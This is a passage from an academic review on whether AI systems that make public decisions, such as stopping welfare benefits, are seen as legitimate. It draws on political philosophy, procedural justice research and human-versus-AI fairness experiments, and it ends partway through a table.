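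Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A junta with excellent economists might guide people better than an elected parliament, yet many people would still think the parliament had the better claim to rule. Raz's defenders can answer that the junta could outperform the parliament without meeting all his conditions, but they then have to explain how much of the parliament's claim comes from how people chose it.

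### Accurate but beyond understanding

Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to machines. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He distinguishes this worry from one about privacy, because people might know exactly what data a government collects about them and still be unable to follow how it reaches its decisions.

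Danaher says that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, even if they know the system is reliable. On this view, publishing the benefit system's error rate would not give the system the right to decide, however low the rate was.

Danaher still takes the case for such systems seriously, because they may make better and fairer decisions. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities by reducing officials' discretion, and he suspects that some people prefer human officials because they expect them to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks societies must weigh understanding and participation against gains in accuracy and fairness. He also doubts that human review would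 solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system, or may have to rely on experts who can, which would bring back rule by experts. A family could therefore win a right of appeal but find nobody able to judge its case independently.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. On that view, the remedy for the family would be simpler. If a caseworker could recalculate the family's income from payslips and restore the payment, it might not matter that nobody could explain how the system had gone wrong.

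Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives a duty to explain from the nature of governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms. He argues that power must serve good aims, be used through proper procedures and be held by the right people. He adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. Officials and companies that govern with algorithms therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the people whose cases they decide.

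Citizens would need to know who had set the system's rules and whether anyone had the authority to set them, so a better letter to the family would not satisfy this requirement. Lazar illustrates the concentration of power with COMPAS, software that informs decisions about detaining people before trial in the United States. The head of the company that makes it could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. In *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "Algorithmic City", Lazar finds it very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet the publicity requirement, because they are so inscrutable.

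Independent audits might justify confidence in such AI systems, just as successful trials make it reasonable for patients to take a drug even if nobody knows how it works. But a trial does not show who may force a patient to take the drug. For Lazar, evidence of accuracy likewise helps show whether decisions are correct, but not whether the right people are making them in the right way.

### What each theory predicts

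None of these arguments is evidence of what the public believes. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. It would also be a mistake to infer public acceptance from a theory of legitimacy, since people may believe that accuracy gives a right to rule even if philosophers can prove that it doesn't. But the theories can serve as rough models of ordinary reasoning, and they lead to different predictions.

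Suppose an experiment describes four versions of the benefit system. Two have no safeguards. The other two operate under a law with broad support, give families reasons for decisions, and let them appeal. These safeguards make the system easier to justify to people who distrust it.

| Wrong decisions to stop payments | Safeguards | Belief in the right to decide, if people reason like Raz | Belief in the right to decide, if people reason like Estlund |
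|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | No | Low | Low |
| 20 in 100 | Yes | Higher, if appeals correct mistakes | Moderate |
| 1 in 100 | No | High | Still low |
| 1 in 100 | Yes | Little higher than without safeguards | High |

If people reason like Raz, they should believe more strongly in the system's right to decide as it becomes more accurate, and care less about safeguards as there are fewer mistakes to correct. If they reason like Estlund, greater accuracy should not convince them that a system without an acceptable justification has any right to decide. Accuracy could still count once such a justification exists, because Estlund does not think fairness is all that matters in democracy. If it were, he points out, tossing a coin would be as good as holding an election.

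Experimenters could separate the two models more sharply by varying what participants hear about other people's opinions. They could take participants who already believe the system is accurate and tell half of them that many sensible citizens who saw the same audits disagree. Participants who reason like Raz should not change their view of the system's right to decide if they still think it is accurate. Those who reason like Estlund should become less willing to grant it that right, even if they trust it as much as before.

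An experiment to test whether people want an appeal for anything besides a correct result would have to keep the final error rate the same with and without an appeal, and participants would have to believe that it was the same. If people were still more likely to think that the system had a right to decide when it allowed an appeal, greater accuracy could not be the reason.

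## What makes people accept human authorities

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used experiments and surveys to study whether people want a hearing only for the sake of a correct or favourable result. Nearly all of this research concerns human authorities such as judges, police officers and managers. Many researchers believe that fair treatment does more than good results to persuade people that they ought to obey. If the same holds for machines, people would probably not accept the authority of an AI system without procedures. But some of these researchers have also found that people hardly care about procedure under certain conditions, one of which resembles a belief that a machine is wise and benevolent.

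### Control and standing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this line of research with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book of experiments on ways of settling disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which is the chance to choose and present the evidence that a third party will judge. In one experiment, students played a business game and then stood trial on a charge of spying on a rival company. Some had a lawyer who argued their side, while for others a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. Those with their own lawyer rated the trial fairer, even when they lost.

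Thibaut and Walker argued that people who take a dispute to a judge give up control over the decision, so they want to keep control over the evidence as their remaining way to influence it. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), calls this an instrumental theory because it assumes people value control as an indirect way to get a favourable outcome. On this theory, people value being heard only if it might change the decision. A family that has lost a payment would want a hearing before a caseworker who could restore it, but would see no point in telling its story to one who could not.

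Tyler and E. Allan Lind also argued, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), that people learn from how an authority treats them whether they count as full members of the group it acts for. A judge who listens to a shopkeeper for ten minutes shows that the shopkeeper's view deserves attention, even if the fine stays the same. By this reasoning, a family might resent the AI system's curt message even if they knew they no longer qualified for the benefit.

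In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested the two accounts on 179 undergraduates. An experimenter set each student a goal for a scheduling task. Some students could comment on the goal before it was fixed, some only afterwards, when their comments could not change it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than students who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of voice.

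Both accounts therefore seem partly right, since people want influence but also value a hearing that gives them none. An agency could exploit this by inviting families to comment on decisions it did not intend to reconsider. The students had little at stake, though, and a family that lost its income after a pointless hearing might well feel insulted by it. The two accounts also disagree about whether procedure should become more valuable as a decider makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) put this question to job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

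### Why Chicagoans obeyed the law

Tyler wanted to know whether fair treatment affects obedience outside the laboratory. In spring 1984, interviewers telephoned 1,575 randomly selected Chicago residents, and a year later they called back a random 804 of them. The interviewers asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and about three possible reasons for obeying them: the risk of punishment, their own moral views and the legitimacy of the authorities.

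Tyler defines obedience from legitimacy as obeying because one feels that the authority "has the right to dictate behavior". This is close to the belief at issue in the benefit case, and Tyler distinguishes it from agreement with the order. He notes that during the Vietnam War, Americans who believed in their government's legitimacy fought even if they thought the war was unwise. People would instead have to infer an AI system's right to command from its good judgment.

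Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), a short account of this research, reports that personal morality had the strongest influence on whether people obeyed, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment. It also cites Robert MacCoun's review of research on drug use, in which perceived risk could explain about 5 per cent of the variation.

Tyler then looked at people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts and had something at stake, which excluded witnesses and jurors (652 people in the first round of interviews and 291 in the second). Those who thought the authorities had used fair procedures were more likely to regard them as legitimate. Interviewees judged fairness mainly by things such as whether the officials were honest, were polite and let them speak, rather than by the result.

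Tyler separately interviewed people who had gone to traffic court in Chicago, where judges often dismissed minor cases on the ground that coming to court was punishment enough. The defendants paid no fine and left with no record, yet Tyler consistently found them angry, because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling on it. But a person who has already escaped a fine is free to care about principle. A family that expected to lose its income would probably be delighted if the agency restored the payment without giving it a hearing.

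According to Tyler, people usually judge whether a procedure is fair mainly by four things: whether they can take part, whether decisions are neutral and based on facts and consistent rules, whether they are treated with respect, and whether the authority seems honest and seems to have considered their needs. The benefit system might do well on neutrality, since it applies the same rules to everyone. It does badly on participation, and the family has no evidence that anybody considered its needs.

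In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton (1991) praised the Chicago data but was cautious about the conclusions. Hamilton pointed out that Tyler's causal models are theories that fit the data, and that other models might fit equally well. This risk is greatest in the analyses that follow people over time, which are the most complicated and rest on the fewest interviews, so Hamilton thought these results most needed replication.

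Hamilton also suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. Tyler himself notes that revolutionary leaders talk mostly about who gets what, and seldom about procedure. Hamilton suggests that fair procedures can keep citizens patient with a government for a while, but perhaps not if they are short of food. Most of the Chicagoans' dealings with the law were minor by comparison. A family that has lost the money it lives on may care more than the Chicagoans did about what the agency decided, and less about how it decided.

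The Chicagoans were also judging institutions whose right to give orders most of them already took for granted. According to Tyler, nearly everyone in the United States accepts a duty to obey even laws they think are mistaken. His interviews show how good or bad encounters relate to that existing sense of duty, but they can't show how people would come to feel it toward a new kind of authority.

### Politer police

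Police work offers a way to test whether fair treatment makes people see an authority as legitimate. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) argued that nobody had yet shown that it does. They accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate and obey the law, but all three might have a common cause. Someone who grew up among people who hated the police might remember a routine stop as insulting, deny that officers had the right to stop him, and break the law more often. In that case, training officers to be polite would change little.

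Tyler replied in *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?* (2017) that surveys, studies over time and experiments together supported the causal claim well enough to guide reform. In an earlier review, Tyler (2015) concluded that perceived legitimacy influences compliance and cooperation with the police at least as much as the risk of punishment does. He also cites Raymond Paternoster and colleagues (1997), who found that people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when officers were seldom watching. But Nagin and Telep's objection applies to this result too, because the police had not treated people well or badly at random.

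A randomized trial avoids the objection, because chance determines which people get the better treatment. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, including Tyler, reported an influential one in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013). They studied 60 roadside operations in Queensland, Australia, where police stopped drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. At half of the operations, officers followed their usual routine, which took less than 30 seconds. At the rest, they used a longer script in which they explained that they had picked the driver at random, talked about road deaths, asked for the driver's views on police priorities and thanked the driver. Officers then gave drivers questionnaires to take home.

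Drivers who heard the script thought the police had treated them more fairly, and they expressed somewhat more favourable views of the police in general. Only about one driver in eight returned the questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually well disposed towards the police. Nearly all the drivers passed the test and drove on, so the trial shows that a minute of courtesy can improve people's opinion of an authority that has not penalised them.

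Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried a similar script with road police in Scotland and got the opposite result. Drivers who got the script were less satisfied with the encounter and thought the officers less fair than drivers who got the usual treatment. The script had no significant effect on drivers' general trust in the police or belief in their legitimacy. MacQueen and Bradford later traced the failure partly to the officers. Scotland had just merged its regional police forces into one, morale was low, and many officers felt that their own managers were treating them unfairly, so they may have delivered the script with little conviction.

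This explanation is itself a procedural justice theory, applied to the police as employees, but it makes the Queensland result harder to generalise. If the effect of a script depends on the officer's sincerity, people are responding to more than the words. A machine would never deliver the script resentfully, but people might not take its courtesy as a sign of respect, since they might think that nobody was there to respect them.

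David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a more ambitious trial, *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, in 120 small, high-crime areas of Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 28 officers to an intensive course in procedural justice or to ordinary preparation, and the officers then patrolled the areas for nine months. Observers who accompanied the patrols found that the trained officers gave people more chance to speak and treated them more neutrally and respectfully. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Where they patrolled, recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other areas, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force.

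Residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not change significantly. Many of them may never have met a trained officer, so the effect on people who did could have been larger. Still, crime fell without a measurable increase in legitimacy, which suggests that the course worked by some means other than strengthening people's sense of obligation. The result also supports Nagin and Telep's doubt about inferring causes from surveys, since observers saw a clear change in how officers treated people, but it had no detectable effect on the belief in legitimacy that surveys link to such treatment.

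In these trials, a large improvement in treatment added little to legitimacy. Perhaps poor treatment would also take little away, but the trials can't show how much legitimacy an AI system would lose by having no procedures, because they changed only the officers' manner. A Queensland driver who failed the breath test could still contest the charge in court, whichever version of the stop he had experienced, and an arrested Houston resident still had a right to a lawyer. No one in the trials lost the protections that the family in the benefit case lacks.

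### When the result is what counts

Other researchers think that procedural justice theory exaggerates what any procedure can achieve. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of procedure and outcome favourability in many vignette and field experiments. As the theory predicts, people were more willing to accept a decision when they thought the procedure was fair, but whether the decision went their way had a much larger effect.

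They also found that getting a favourable decision makes people think the procedure is fairer. Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of people who thought their hearing was fair accepted the ruling, against 30 per cent of those who thought it was unfair. Many in the first group may have thought the hearing was fair because they won. If a court gave everyone a better hearing but just as many people lost, acceptance might rise by far less than 50 points.

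This is a serious problem for surveys like Tyler's, but procedure can still matter in the benefit case. An agency mainly needs acceptance from the families it decides against, and procedure seems to matter more to them. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies in 1996 and found that people usually react more strongly to the fairness of a procedure when the outcome is bad for them.

The importance of procedure also depends on what researchers mean by acceptance. When Tyler, Kenneth Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw (1985) studied satisfaction with government, the perceived fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with what they got as the perceived fairness of procedures did. Lind and Tyler concluded from research of this kind that procedure affects people's attitudes to institutions and authorities more strongly than their attitudes to particular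 results. An experiment that measures only whether people accept one decision may therefore underestimate how much procedure affects their belief that an authority has the right to decide.

The tax experiment by Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2024) avoids some of the problems of questionnaires, since participants spent real earnings on a vote. Engel explains that the experimenters chose ten recipients so that most students would probably support some but not others. A random draw could therefore send a student's money to an organisation they disliked, and a vote offered some protection against this. The experimenters think the students wanted a vote for much the same reason that litigants, according to Thibaut and Walker, want control over the evidence.

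But someone who enjoyed taking part for its own sake might also pay more for a vote that counted for more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people value influence than that they value only influence. It also did not involve an authority that judged anyone's conduct or needs, so a student whose tax went to the wrong charity had no reason to feel that the experimenters had treated him as less than a full member of the community.

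Moral conviction can also outweigh procedure. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, argue that people treat some outcomes as "moral mandates", which justice requires regardless of how they are reached. They first asked 61 students how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, with statements about criminal trials. Average agreement was above 7 for statements such as that the only just outcome for a guilty defendant is a conviction, but only 5.08 for a statement that it was tolerable for some guilty people to go free for lack of proof.

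In the next experiment, 136 students each read one of twelve versions of a newspaper story about a burglar who had murdered a young married couple. In some versions the suspect had boasted of the crime to his friends, in others a different man had boasted of it, and in the rest people who knew the case disagreed about whether the suspect was guilty. The detective either told a magistrate honestly that he knew little about his informer, or lied to get a search warrant. The court then convicted or acquitted the suspect.

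When students knew whether the suspect was guilty, their ratings of the outcome depended far more on whether the verdict was correct than on whether the procedure was fair. Correctness explained 41 per cent of the variation in ratings, and fairness explained 3 per cent. When guilt was unclear, students rated the outcome at 1.04 on a scale from −4 to +4 if the detective had been honest, and at −0.41 if he had lied. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

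Skitka and Houston then tested a far worse violation with another 123 students, using a story in which the suspect always died. Either a court convicted him after a proper trial and the state executed him, or a victim's father shot him on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew the suspect was guilty thought his death about as fair in either case, and students who knew he was innocent thought it about equally unfair. The trial made a clear difference only when guilt was uncertain. Fairness ratings then averaged 0.35 after a trial and −1.29 after the shooting.

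Skitka and Houston had only about 20 students for each version of this story, and about 11 in the earlier experiment, so they could easily have missed moderate effects of procedure. But the pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen followed a national sample of Americans through the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought his father for custody. Federal officers eventually took him from the relatives by force. The strength of people's moral convictions about where he belonged predicted whether they accepted the decision and thought it fair. Their views before the raid of how fair the authorities were did not significantly improve the prediction.

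None of this shows that moral conviction makes people believe someone has a right to decide. A student can think a murderer got what he deserved without thinking the father had any right to shoot him. Students in the second experiment answered questions about whether the suspect deserved his fate and whether the outcome was fair, and their answers fit that view. Similarly, people might be glad that an AI system had stopped a fraudster's benefit but deny that it should have the power to stop anyone's.

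The experiments do suggest that outsiders will miss a hearing more than the family whose case is decided. A family that has its payslips in front of it often knows whether it qualifies, so a wrong decision will seem unfair to it with or without a hearing. Outsiders do not know. They are in the same position as the students who read about a suspect whose guilt was uncertain, and a fair trial mattered to those students. But if outsiders think the AI system is almost infallible, they may take its decision as proof that the family did not qualify, and feel no need for a hearing. Skitka and Houston did not test this, because their readers learned the truth from someone's boasting, not from the court whose verdict they were judging.

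### Trust in place of a hearing

Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind (1998) give the strongest reason in this literature to expect that people could accept a wise authority without procedures. In *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?*, they proposed that people use fair treatment as a substitute for knowledge they lack. People under an authority's power want to know whether it will exploit them or shut them out. As van den Bos explains in *Trust in Social Institutions*, finding out directly takes long experience, which most people don't have. But they can form an impression of how fairly the authority treats them from a few encounters, so they use that impression to decide whether to trust it.

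If this is correct, fair treatment should matter less to people who already know whether they can trust the authority. The three psychologists tested this in two experiments. They led some participants to think an authority was trustworthy, led others to think it was untrustworthy, and told the rest nothing about its trustworthiness. They also varied whether participants could voice their opinion before the authority decided. Having a voice considerably improved reactions to the decision among participants who knew nothing about the authority, but made much less difference to those who had reason to trust or distrust it.

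Suppose ten years of audits have convinced most people that the benefit system is wise and well disposed towards them. A hearing would normally help them judge whether the authority might exploit them, but they think they already know. On this theory, they should react to the system's decisions in much the same way whether or not they get a hearing. The theory also implies that hearings would do little for a system people already distrusted. If an agency added them after a scandal, families might accept its decisions no more readily than before.

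To find a hearing unnecessary, however, people would have to trust the authority, not just believe it is accurate. Van den Bos defines trust as believing that others mean us well, will consider our interests if they can and will not harm us on purpose if they can avoid it. Whether people find someone trustworthy depends on that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. The published error rate gives the family evidence of the AI system's ability, but not of whether the system, or the agency that runs it, cares what happens to people who lose their benefit.

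People usually judge an institution's intentions by the behavior of its representatives, such as civil servants or judges. A system that sends only short messages gives them no representative to observe. They might instead judge the minister who introduced it, rely on friends' experiences, or check the audits for signs of good intentions, such as whether the agency corrects the mistakes it finds. But the benefit system lacks a procedure for correcting mistakes. Without fair treatment, people therefore have less evidence that the system is benevolent, even though their belief in its benevolence was supposed to make fair treatment unnecessary.

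Van den Bos also describes a reason to care about fairness that might remain even when people know about the authority. People who feel uncertain about themselves and their place in society, which is different from lacking information, are especially alert to how powerful institutions treat them. He calls this feeling personal uncertainty and compares it to an alarm signal. A family that has just lost its income has good reason to feel it. Even if they knew the system was accurate and well meant, they could still want some sign that they belonged to the society that had cut off their money.

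Later research on employees makes the prediction for trusted authorities less clear. Across five studies, Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found that trust in management changes how outcomes and procedures combine. Employees who trusted management reacted especially badly when they got an unfavourable outcome through an unfair procedure. Employees who distrusted management reacted especially well when they got a favourable outcome through a fair one. Invented satisfaction ratings out of ten show the pattern:

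| What the employee gets | Trusts management | Distrusts management |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, fair procedure | 8 | 7 |
| Good outcome, unfair procedure | 7 | 4 |
| Bad outcome, fair procedure | 7 | 4 |
| Bad outcome, unfair procedure | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the trusting employee is nearly as satisfied when only the outcome or only the procedure is bad as when neither is, presumably because he gives management the benefit of the doubt. When both are bad, he can no longer do so, and his rating falls to the level of the employee who never trusted management. Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found the same pattern in three further studies that looked at how fair the outcome was. Their explanation is that people expect good treatment from authorities they trust and react strongly when they don't get it.

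The family in the benefit case gets a bad outcome and no procedure. According to the 1998 experiments, its trust in the system should make the missing hearing matter less, but the studies of employees imply that a bad outcome without a hearing should hurt a trusting family especially badly. Van den Bos took part in both lines of research. They may be compatible, because participants in the experiments received information about an authority, whereas the employees had a continuing relationship with their managers and had come to expect certain things of them.

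People's reactions would then depend on what they expect from a machine they trust. Someone who trusts the AI system only to calculate incomes correctly does not expect it to listen, so the lack of a hearing does not contradict their expectations. But people who think it cares about families may well expect it to listen, and may feel betrayed by a two-line message. A reputation for benevolence could therefore protect the system while its decisions were favourable, but make the disappointment worse when they were not.

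The system's power over people's lives may add to the difficulty. In field studies and a laboratory experiment, Marius van Dijke, David De Cremer and David Mayer found that unfair procedures reduced followers' trust in a leader more when the leader had a lot of power over them (*The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, 2010). The loss of trust in turn affected how legitimate and charismatic followers thought the leader was. If the same is true of machines, unfair procedures would reduce trust more in a system that can stop a family's income than in one that recommends films, and people may then be less inclined to see the system as legitimate or extraordinarily gifted.

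An experiment could test which of these predictions is right for AI. Participants would first learn that a benefit system was highly accurate, and half would also read convincing evidence that its operator put families' interests first. The experimenter would then tell them that the system had rejected their own application, some after a hearing and some without one, and ask whether it had the right to do so. The hearing should matter less to those who had read about the operator's good intentions if trust replaces procedure, and more if trust raises expectations.

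People whom the system never harms would find it easiest to keep trusting it. A family that wrongly loses its benefit may have documents that prove the mistake, but everyone else sees only the low error rate in the audits. Unless they heard from such families, they could go on believing that the system was wise and kind and that hearings were unnecessary.

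## Experiments comparing human and AI deciders

Research on how people react to judges, police officers and managers may not apply to machines. Vignette experiments can test this by changing only the decider and asking participants how fair the decision or the procedure was. The human–AI fairness gap is the difference between the average ratings of the human and the AI system, and many experiments on legal decisions have found a gap in favour of humans. A fairness rating is weaker evidence of perceived legitimacy than a stated belief that the decider has a right to decide, because someone can think a machine handled a case fairly and still deny that it should have handled it. But Tyler's surveys linked perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, so the gap is a reasonable place to start.

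### John Smith and the robot judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two vignette experiments in the United States. For the first, in September 2020, they recruited 1,710 people to match the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, and the dispute went to arbitration. In another, police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he was asking for bail. In the third, he had pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a teller died of a heart attack while John was robbing a bank, and he faced five to fifteen years in prison. John always lost, receiving no refund, no bail or the maximum sentence.

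The experimenters randomly varied whether the decider was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants read that the decider was highly accurate in both the human and algorithm conditions. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart anyone could trace, while the others were too complex to describe in simple terms.

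Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average. In March 2021 the experimenters repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58 points. That is about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, which means that many participants who read about the algorithm gave higher ratings than some who read about the judge.

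In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the stories was much larger. Participants gave an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence about 4.4 on average, and a human arbitrator who refused a refund only 3.6. Chen and his co-authors suggest that people may see public courts as fairer than private arbitration. The facts of the cases may also explain the difference, since John had admitted his crime but may well have been right about his camera. If Chen and his co-authors are correct, a machine's standing depends on that of the institution that uses it, as one would expect if people accept it on legal-rational grounds.

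### Making up for the machine

In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30. Both increases were about as large for the algorithm as for the judge.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose "algorithmic offsetting", or giving an AI decider procedures that the human one lacks to make up for its lower rating. The gains from a hearing and from an interpretable decision add up to about 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human and the AI. An algorithm that offered both got ratings that did not differ significantly from those of a human judge who offered neither.

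Offsetting works only against a poor human procedure. A judge who also held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision would still seem fairer than the machine. An agency whose officials already hear every family before stopping a payment, as *Goldberg* requires, could not close the gap by adding a hearing when it switched to a machine. The benefit system is a machine that holds no hearings and gives no explanations, so it has all three disadvantages. Chen and his co-authors also warn that an operator could use offsetting to deceive people, by holding long hearings that never change a decision or by giving soothing but false explanations.

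### Would a more accurate machine lose the penalty?

The second experiment also examined why people rated the algorithm lower. Participants estimated how often the decider was correct, and said whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. Chen and his co-authors calculated that beliefs about accuracy could account for 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. They conclude that the gap may shrink or even reverse where algorithms can be shown to decide better than people.

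The figures do not support the conclusion that a machine could gain acceptance by being wise and that its inability to listen like a human would hardly matter. The 2 per cent depends on how differently participants rated John's opportunity to speak before the algorithm and before the judge, and on how much those ratings affected their view of fairness. Either could be small, and the figure does not show which. It also measures only what voice adds to the gap between the two deciders, not how much participants cared about a hearing before either of them. A hearing raised ratings half as much as replacing the algorithm with a judge did.

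Perceived accuracy also leaves most of the gap unexplained. In the analysis, the algorithm's total fairness penalty was 0.59 points, and 0.42 points would have remained if participants had thought both deciders equally accurate. For example, if participants thought the judge got 70 cases in 100 right and the algorithm 65, that five-case deficit would account for the other 0.17 points. Assuming that each additional case counts the same, they would have to believe the algorithm got about 82 cases right, twelve more than the judge, to cancel the remaining 0.42 points.

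Such a belief may be hard to create. Participants had just read that the algorithm and the judge were both accurate "to a very high degree", yet they still thought the algorithm was less accurate. They also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so some may have rated the algorithm less accurate because they had already called it unfair. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that their calculation rests on a strong assumption they cannot check.

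Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, got a different answer. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, based on the risk of violent crime; which pupils a school should admit, based on their chances of graduating; and where to settle refugees, based on their chances of finding work. Each participant saw one of four procedures applied to all three decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without learning the outcomes.

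| Who decides | Police patrols | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

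Overall, participants rated the algorithm a quarter of a point less fair than the human, less than half the gap in the bail experiment. But they thought the two were about equally accurate, with average ratings of 4.83 for the algorithm and 4.90 for the human. Beliefs about accuracy explained none of the fairness gap between them, though they partly explained why participants thought a human and an algorithm together were fairer than a human alone.

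The two results may differ partly because participants in the bail experiment doubted the algorithm's accuracy, whereas those who read about patrols and schools did not. In both experiments, some of the penalty remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Neither experiment shows how people respond when they believe a machine is much more accurate than any human, which is what perceived wisdom would mean. Testing that requires experiments that also vary the error rate.

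### Which human, and how much of one

The algorithm had no disadvantage in the policing case, because participants rated human police officers lower than the other human deciders. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the lower rating reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Participants may have rated humans higher in school admissions because a board, rather than one person, made the decision.

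They also cite several studies in which people favored machines. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students expected an algorithm to make fairer and less biased university admissions decisions than a committee. Rosanna Nagtegaal found that public employees thought algorithms were fairer for simple tasks and humans were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. In some of these cases, people may have been rejecting a particular human authority, just as a family might prefer any machine to a contemptuous caseworker.

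A human who usually relied on the algorithm scored almost as well as a human who did all the work (4.84 against 4.89). Participants seem to have been content with a person who could intervene, even one who seldom did. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a larger pair of experiments on bail, sentencing and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation and keep the final say eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partially among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones but made little distinction between human judges and humans working with AI.

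This is encouraging for a government that wants to automate, but the paper on the 2026 experiments warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If one official working 2,000 hours a year had to approve all 100,000 of the benefit system's decisions to stop payments, they would have 72 seconds for each. On this evidence, many people would consider that procedure about as fair as one in which a caseworker had studied the file.

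The reason a token reviewer helps so much is less clear. People may want somebody to answer for the decision, so that the reviewer supplies some of the procedural accountability the machine lacks. Or they may overestimate how many mistakes a reviewer can catch in 72 seconds. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that the reviewer had never changed a decision but would lose her job if the system went badly wrong.

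### What the letter says

Giving reasons for a decision can also narrow the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, a working paper published in 2026 in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They surveyed 4,250 people in Germany who matched the national population in age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. They then saw the authority's letter in each case. Some letters had an official's signature, while others had none and said the decision was fully automated.

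The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, every mother learned there was no place for her child. The table shows how much fairer participants thought this refusal was when an official had signed it. The ratings combine the fairness of the outcome and the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reason in the letter | Human–AI fairness gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.81 |
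| The general rule for allocating places | 0.51 |
| The rule, and that centres further away might have had a place | 0.36 |
| The rule, and that the centres she chose were full | 0.26 |

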